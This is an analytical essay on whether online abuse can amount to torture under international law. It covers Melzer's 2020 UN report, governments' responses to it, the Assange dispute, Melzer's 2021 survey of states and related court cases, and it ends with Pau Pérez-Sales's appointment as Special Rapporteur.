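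Cakal complains that the law has protected people less than its defenders claim, but he does not want it to protect fewer people. Other writers worry about the word "torture". Newbery and Dehghantanha believe cybertorture is possible, but call it "dangerous" to use the word loosely, because this detracts from the severity of torture in law. They point out that news reports already use the word for cyberbullying. Pham, in *Cyber-Torture as a New Threat to Human Rights in Digital Age*, would reserve it for "the most objectively serious forms of ill-treatment".

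None of these authors follows the advice consistently. Newbery and Dehghantanha think that many phishing emails meet the tests of pain and intention, and Pham repeats the point. Pham's paper also shows how easily a new term can pick up other meanings. In a footnote, he credits Melzer with defining cybertorture as a crime in which attackers use electromagnetic weapons against millions of people, but Melzer's report contains no such definition.

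A further objection to the word "cybertorture" is that governments may be less willing to accept strict rules against torture if they think the rules also cover online insults. States must currently make torture a crime and may not excuse it even in an emergency, and prisoners under interrogation would have the most to lose if governments resisted those rules. Broad laws against online abuse can also serve the powerful. Pérez-Sales and Serra report that Ugandan authorities charged the activist Stella Nyanzi with cyber harassment in 2017 after she called the president "a pair of buttocks" on Facebook.

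But reserving the word "torture" for exceptional cases also has drawbacks. The European Court has said that torture carries a "special stigma", and Cakal argues that this stigma has become a barrier to recognising it. He cites the anthropologist Toby Kelly, who observes that a harm supposed to be beyond comparison also becomes impossible to measure. Victims without visible injuries then struggle to show that they were tortured, and torturers have a reason to avoid leaving marks.

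*Cyberviolence Against Women Under International Human Rights Law* criticises two judgments in which the European Court treated online abuse of women as a violation of the right to private life. States may lawfully limit that right, and the article argues that this classification understates how serious the abuse is. It says the Court should instead apply article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits inhuman or degrading treatment as well as torture.

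That is a better solution for most online abuse, since article 3 allows no exceptions for either. A court could condemn the abuse without stretching the definition of torture. ICIT has a similar advantage over cybertorture, although its users still need to say whether they allege torture or other ill-treatment. Calling a campaign torture makes sense when it meets every element of the definition, but using the word for lesser abuse invites governments to dismiss the whole complaint.

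### Companies, criminals and the state

Melzer's warning about companies and organised criminals is hard to reconcile with the UN Convention against Torture, which requires official involvement. In paragraph 27, he separates the "substantive" parts of the definition, which describe the conduct, from the "attributive" part, which determines when a state is responsible. On this view, a gang that torments someone online could commit torture in substance even if no state was responsible. But article 1 of the Convention makes official involvement part of the definition, so if no official consented or acquiesced, the gang has committed a serious crime but not torture under the Convention.

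Melzer argued in his United Nations report on domestic violence that state acquiescence covers some private abuse. The Committee against Torture takes a similar view, quoted in OMCT's *Protecting Women from Violence through the UN Convention against Torture* (2019), that the principle applies when states fail to protect people from rape, domestic violence, female genital mutilation and trafficking.

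Pérez-Sales and Serra extend this reasoning to the internet and argue that a state facilitates ICIT if it does nothing about known, recurring attacks on women or activists. This is persuasive if a woman repeatedly reports death threats and the police refuse to investigate, but much less so if they investigate properly and cannot trace the sender. If that also counted as facilitation, every unsolved case of severe online abuse could make the state responsible for torture.

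Newbery (2020), in *Digital Rights are Human Rights*, sees "no barriers" to meeting the requirement of official involvement by digital means. That is true in principle, since an official can order a smear campaign just as one can order a beating. Deciding who else is responsible is harder. Pérez-Sales asks whether the torturer is the operator, the ministry, the vendor, the data broker, the company that integrated the system or the platform that spread the harm, and he expects this to be harder to determine than severity in many cases.

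Paragraph 34 of Melzer's report suggests where responsibility lies, because it holds responsible those who contribute "knowingly and purposefully". A minister who orders a campaign to break a dissident is clearly responsible. A spyware company may be complicit if its managers learn of the plan and keep helping. A data broker who sold the dissident's address without knowing why the buyer wanted it is not complicit. Nor is a platform whose software automatically promoted smears against the dissident, unless the people running it knew about the campaign and chose to assist it.

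Pérez-Sales also wants technology companies to have duties of due diligence, and victims to have remedies for harm caused by the companies' algorithms. Such rules could apply to the data broker and the platform because they need not require an intention to cause suffering. They would not make either of them a torturer, because torture requires that intention, and many careless acts can together cause severe suffering without anyone intending it.

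### Proving it

Pérez-Sales says the evidence is thin, because most of the literature is legal or normative and there is little clinical research on the harm. He regards victims' accounts as a necessary starting point but not as sufficient evidence. He thinks it is impossible to distinguish institutional coercion from other online conflicts or from persecutory beliefs without comparative data and independent confirmation of the coercion.

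Real persecution and mistaken beliefs can also occur together. Pérez-Sales and Serra write that H, the Nicaraguan nurse, had both real and exaggerated fears and could no longer tell real from imaginary danger. A patient may therefore be persecuted even if a psychiatrist finds some of her fears unfounded, though severe distress does not prove that a government caused it.

Cakal notes that the European Court helps prisoners with this problem by applying a presumption against the state when a person enters detention in good health and leaves in bad health. That is reasonable because the authorities control what happens in a cell. The same presumption would be unfair when someone falls ill at home during an anonymous campaign, because the state does not control the rest of that person's life.

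Pérez-Sales therefore proposes research that looks for patterns across many people. In case-control studies, researchers might compare journalists with severe trauma symptoms to similar journalists without them, and check how many in each group had been under confirmed surveillance. They could also compare cases within populations that have experienced documented surveillance or repression, so that the finding does not rest on victims' beliefs about who was watching them. Long-term follow-up would show whether the harm lasts after the campaign ends. Victims' accounts would be most valuable as part of such studies.

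Research of this kind could show that certain campaigns predictably cause severe suffering, which would help to establish intention as well as severity. It would still have biases, because people who have their phones tested for spyware often already suspected it and may be more frightened than other targets. A pattern across a group also cannot prove what happened to one person, so a court would still need medical evidence about the victim, technical evidence of the attack and evidence connecting it to officials.

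The need for such evidence also limits how courts could use Pérez-Sales's criteria. He treats concealment and deniability as aggravating factors, and they may well make a proven campaign worse. But they cannot replace proof, because a complete lack of evidence against the state would then count as a sign of its guilt.

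## What governments, courts and campaigners did with the report

Melzer presented his report to the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 28 February 2020. About forty delegations spoke in the debate. They agreed that mental torture is as unlawful as physical torture, and some wanted national laws to define it.

Speakers raised digital abuse in both sessions. In the morning, they noted that the report had identified cyber torture as "an emerging area of concern", according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Starts Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on Torture*. In the afternoon, speakers worried that new technologies let perpetrators inflict psychological torture "without the need for physical proximity" (UN Geneva, 2020). UN Geneva attributes these views only to "speakers" or "delegations", and the statements that individual delegations published suggest that these plurals can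 refer to a single delegation.

The Philippines told the Human Rights Council that its Anti-Torture Act of 2009 already covers psychological torture, defined as acts by a person in authority "calculated to affect or confuse the mind" or to undermine a person's dignity and morale (Philippine Mission to the UN in Geneva, *43rd Human Rights Council Session*, 2020). It then asked Melzer for examples of national laws that define cyber torture. UN Geneva's account of his replies includes no example.

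The Irish Department of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of Ireland* (2020) called attempts to exclude psychological torture from the definition of torture "deeply worrying". UN Geneva reports that worry, too, as coming from "speakers". Ireland also aligned itself with the European Union's statement, but it did not mention cybertorture, and neither did the British statement. This does not mean that either government rejected the idea, since the Philippines had only 90 seconds to speak and other delegations may have had no more. But the apparently shared concern about cybertorture may have come from very few governments.

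In *43rd session of the Human Rights Council Item 3* (2020), the World Organisation Against Torture (OMCT) asked whether state vilification of human rights defenders, "including through cyber-technologies", could create a torturous environment and amount to psychological torture. It named ten countries where it had reported state-sponsored harassment of defenders. Six of those countries, including the Philippines, spoke in the debate. FIACAT, a Christian federation against torture, welcomed the attention to psychological methods but did not raise digital abuse. It wanted officials to learn the Istanbul Protocol, the UN manual on investigating and documenting torture.

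In his closing remarks, Melzer said psychological torture in cyberspace could include vilification, intimidation and threats. That broadly answered OMCT's question, but he did not say how severe such treatment would have to be to count as torture, or whether it could count without detention or violence.

### The case of Julian Assange

Melzer and several governments already disagreed over the best-known application of his wider concept, the case of Julian Assange. Assange, the Australian founder of WikiLeaks, took refuge in Ecuador's London embassy in 2012. Swedish prosecutors wanted to question him about alleged sexual offences, and he feared that Sweden would hand him over to the United States, whose secret documents he had published. Ecuador withdrew his asylum in April 2019, and British police arrested him.

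Melzer visited Assange in Belmarsh prison on 9 and 10 May 2019 with two medical experts. He concluded that over the years Assange had suffered several forms of cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment that together amounted to psychological torture. He wrote to the United Kingdom, the United States, Sweden and Ecuador. UN Geneva reports that he told the UN Human Rights Council in February 2020 that none of this had led to an investigation or redress, and that he was alarmed about the credibility of the human rights system.

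Rita French, the United Kingdom's ambassador for human rights, replied to Melzer in the same debate. She said that the United Kingdom rejected any allegation that Assange had suffered torture "as a result of actions by the UK government" (French, 2020, in *UN Human Rights Council 43*). She denied British responsibility but did not address how much Assange had suffered.

Melzer's case is also weakest on the question of responsibility. Doctors can find signs of prolonged psychological suffering in a prisoner, but an examination cannot show which of four governments caused it, or for what purpose. Melzer's own standard for collective abuse, in paragraph 34, requires evidence of what each government knew and intended. Under that standard, a Swedish prosecutor who pursued a sexual assault complaint in good faith would not be responsible for torture because officials elsewhere wanted to punish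 Assange for publishing secrets.

Whether Assange was powerless was also disputed. Jeremy Hunt, then the British foreign secretary, replied to Melzer in May 2019 that Assange had chosen to hide in the embassy and was always free to leave. Assange could have left, but the police would have arrested him. He also had reason to fear the United States, since American prosecutors made their charges against him public on the day of his arrest. Still, staying indoors to avoid arrest does not by itself make someone a torture victim, or every fugitive would be one. Melzer's claim depends on the abuse he says governments added to the confinement.

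Even if Melzer was right about Assange, the case is poor evidence for cybertorture. Assange spent almost seven years inside one building and then went to prison, so his situation was much closer to ordinary detention than to a government's purely online harassment. Melzer also reached his conclusion nine months before he presented his definition to the Council, so the case was not an independent test of it.

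In Assange's case, the courts did not rule on whether the four governments had tortured him. In January 2021 a London judge refused to extradite him because he might kill himself in an American prison. The High Court reversed that decision after the United States gave assurances about his treatment. In June 2024 he pleaded guilty to one charge under the US Espionage Act, was sentenced to the time he had already served in Belmarsh, and returned to Australia.

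### A survey that few states answered

In 2021 Melzer tried to find out whether governments used his reports, and he describes the results in his last report to the UN Human Rights Council. That June he sent all 193 UN member states a questionnaire about eight reports he had written since 2016. He asked whether each report was relevant to the country and whether it had affected court rulings, legislation, official policies, investigations or public awareness. He sent a reminder in August and accepted late answers until October.

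Seven states replied: Azerbaijan, Iraq, Italy, Mauritius, Poland, Qatar and Switzerland. The report on psychological torture came last.

| Subject of the report | States calling it relevant (of 7) |
|---|---|
| Domestic violence | 6 |
| Strengthening the prohibition of torture | 5 |
| Use of force outside custody | 4 |
| Corruption | 4 |
| States' cooperation with the Special Rapporteur | 3 |
| Migration | 2 |
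| Social and psychological causes of torture | 2 |
| Psychological torture | 1 |

Only one state found the psychological torture report relevant, and it said the report was useful mainly for research and raising awareness. Another replied that its penal code already covered "physical or mental" suffering. Melzer names neither state, but he lists Switzerland among those that did not appear to consider the report relevant. Switzerland was the only government that had given his office extra staff or money in the previous four years.

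Melzer then invited every state to an online meeting on 5 November 2021. Twenty attended, but only Denmark and Guatemala spoke. The others kept their microphones and cameras off, even when he asked whether they would like a searchable database of the reports, and he closed the meeting early.

Melzer concludes that 192 of 193 states "do not appear to regard" the psychological torture report as relevant to them, but he counts the 186 states that never replied as if they had answered no. The same method gives an absurd result for his domestic violence report, the most popular of his reports. Six of the seven states that replied called it relevant, but Melzer reports that 187 of 193 did not appear to think so.

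There are other explanations for the silence. In August 2020, Melzer had sent governments a different questionnaire about his letters and requests to visit. According to one of his earlier UN reports, 31 of 195 governments answered it. It is unlikely that most of those 31 lost interest in torture within a year. The second questionnaire arrived ten months later, during the pandemic, and asked about five kinds of impact for each of eight reports, so a full answer had to cover forty points.

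Melzer's inference also cannot explain how some individual states behaved. The Philippines had asked him a specific question about cybertorture in 2020 but did not return the questionnaire. Denmark did not return it either, but spoke at the online meeting.

When the Council debated the survey in March 2022, Russia's delegate said that studying reports and answering questionnaires takes time and resources, and that governments were not ignoring the reports (Nampijja 2022, *The 49th Regular Session of the Human Rights Council*). Russia was defending itself, since it had not answered. But Melzer accepted part of the point in his closing remarks, acknowledging how much work it takes to deal with reports and questionnaires from dozens of UN experts.

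Lack of time does not fully excuse the 186 governments that did not respond, because governments decide which requests deserve an official's time. Some were also readier to criticise than to take part. The UK Government's *UN Human Rights Council 49* noted Melzer's concern about the failure of "some states" to engage, but did not mention that Britain had not answered him either. Denmark, speaking for the Nordic and Baltic countries, said the findings pointed to a lack of political will, although none of those countries had returned the questionnaire.

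The seven replies are more informative than the 186 missing ones. Even among the governments that answered, the psychological torture report attracted the least interest, and Melzer reports no law, judgment or training manual that any of them changed because of it. Seven self-selected states are too few to represent the rest. The questionnaire also covered the report only as a whole, so it could not measure what governments thought of the six paragraphs on cybertorture.

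### How long influence takes

The survey closed less than two years after the report appeared. Earlier reports by Special Rapporteurs often took longer to have an effect, and Melzer gives several examples. A 2011 report on solitary confinement helped shape the UN's revised minimum rules for prisoners, which the General Assembly adopted in 2015. In 2016 his predecessor, Juan Méndez, called for international standards on interviewing suspects without coercion. Experts spent four years drafting them and launched them in June 2021 as the Méndez Principles, with Melzer's support.

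Rape took even longer to be recognised as torture. A rapporteur's visit report in 1986 and a statement in 1992 described it as a possible form of torture. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights followed these findings in a case against Peru. The European Court of Human Rights adopted the same interpretation in 1997, and the Yugoslavia tribunal did so in 1998.

Melzer mentions the psychological torture report in the same survey only as an example of a report that clarified definitions. He does not name it among the several reports he credits with contributing to the revised Istanbul Protocol, which the UN published in 2022. Those reports deal with investigations, forensic medicine, prison conditions and evidence obtained by torture.

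These successes also involved rules that could be checked. Prison authorities can count the days someone spends in isolation, and a judge can decide whether an interviewer threatened a suspect. Melzer's paragraphs on cybertorture contain no comparable rule that a government could copy into a law or manual, which may be why the Philippines asked for an example.

### In court

One of the closest precedents is the 2016 conviction of two Colombian security officials for the psychological torture of Claudia Julieta Duque, a journalist and human rights defender. Colombia's intelligence service had followed Duque and tapped her phones, and callers had threatened to harm her young daughter. OMCT welcomed the conviction in its 2020 statement.

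Duque was not in custody, and much of the abuse reached her by telephone, so her case supports Melzer's view that a government can torture someone at a distance. It also fits the distinction between threats and mere exposure, because agents who knew where her daughter was had real power over her. But the prosecutors did not need a concept of cybertorture. Their task was also easier than it would have been under article 1 of the Convention, because Colombia's Constitutional Court had removed the word "severe" from the national definition of torture in 2005.

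The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on online abuse by former husbands and partners. It decided one such case, *Buturugă v. Romania*, on 11 February 2020, before Melzer presented his report. A woman complained that her ex-husband had beaten and threatened her, accessed her electronic accounts and copied her private conversations. The Court found that Romania had failed to investigate properly, and criticised the authorities for treating the intrusion as unrelated to the domestic violence. It held that Romania had breached both the prohibition of ill-treatment and the right to private life.

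In *Volodina v. Russia (No. 2)* (2021), a woman's former partner had published her intimate photographs, set up fake profiles in her name, planted a tracking device and threatened to kill her. Russian police delayed so long that it became too late to prosecute him. The Court found that Russia had violated her right to private life.

Both judgments require states to take online abuse seriously, and *Buturugă* shows that judges can consider it together with offline violence. Neither is a precedent for cybertorture, because the Court was deciding whether the authorities had protected women from private individuals and did not have to consider whether officials had used the internet to torture someone psychologically.

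### Campaigners and the new Special Rapporteur

Anti-torture organisations still use the idea. In a legal analysis presented in *This is how digital abuse can become torture* (2026), DIGNITY, the Danish Institute Against Torture, argues that state-sponsored surveillance, threats, harassment and sexualised deepfakes can be torture "in extreme cases". That qualification leaves most online abuse outside the definition, even when a government is behind it.

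Governments have also used the wider concept, mainly against each other. In the 2022 debate, according to Nampijja, Venezuela praised Melzer for speaking about Assange and the psychological torture of journalists, and demanded Assange's release. Venezuela was one of the ten countries OMCT had named for harassing human rights defenders. Melzer complained in his final report that states readily demand respect for human rights from their adversaries but rarely deal with their own abuses.

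Melzer left the post in March 2022 to become a director at the International Committee of the Red Cross, and Alice Jill Edwards, a lawyer, succeeded him. On 8 July 2026 the Council appointed Pau Pérez-Sales, who had proposed ICIT with Serra, to succeed her. He took office on 1 August.

Before the Council made its choice, GQUAL objected in its *Open Letter to the HRC on the Appointment of the Special Rapporteur* that the shortlist consisted entirely of men from Western countries. GQUAL, which campaigns for equal representation of women in international bodies, pointed out that only one of the seven previous rapporteurs had been a woman and that none had come from Africa or the Asia-Pacific region. Melzer had urged the Council in 2022 to prefer a woman, ideally from outside the West.

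In an interview for Ara's *A Catalan psychiatrist, new UN rapporteur against torture* (2026), Pérez-Sales said that lawyers have dominated the subject for forty years and that he wants to give more weight to survivors' experience and to psychological and social methods. He said the work must return to evidence and careful documentation in a polarised political climate. He warned that new technologies and artificial intelligence are producing forms of "purely psychological mistreatment" faster than anyone can respond to them, and gave interrogation, migration control and the identification of demonstrators as examples.

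His appointment gives the idea of digital torture a much more influential advocate, and governments' replies to his letters could help show which allegations are well founded. He will also have to judge cases in which he has already been involved. Ara reports that he worked as an expert witness in the Assange case, and he had praised Melzer's letters about it, so another finding from him on Assange would not be a fresh opinion.

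A lack of money may limit what Pérez-Sales can do. Melzer told the Council in 2020 that Norway had asked for the return of about $100,000 it had donated, which was his office's entire research budget. Pérez-Sales also expects financial difficulties, and the long-term studies of surveillance victims he has called for would be expensive.
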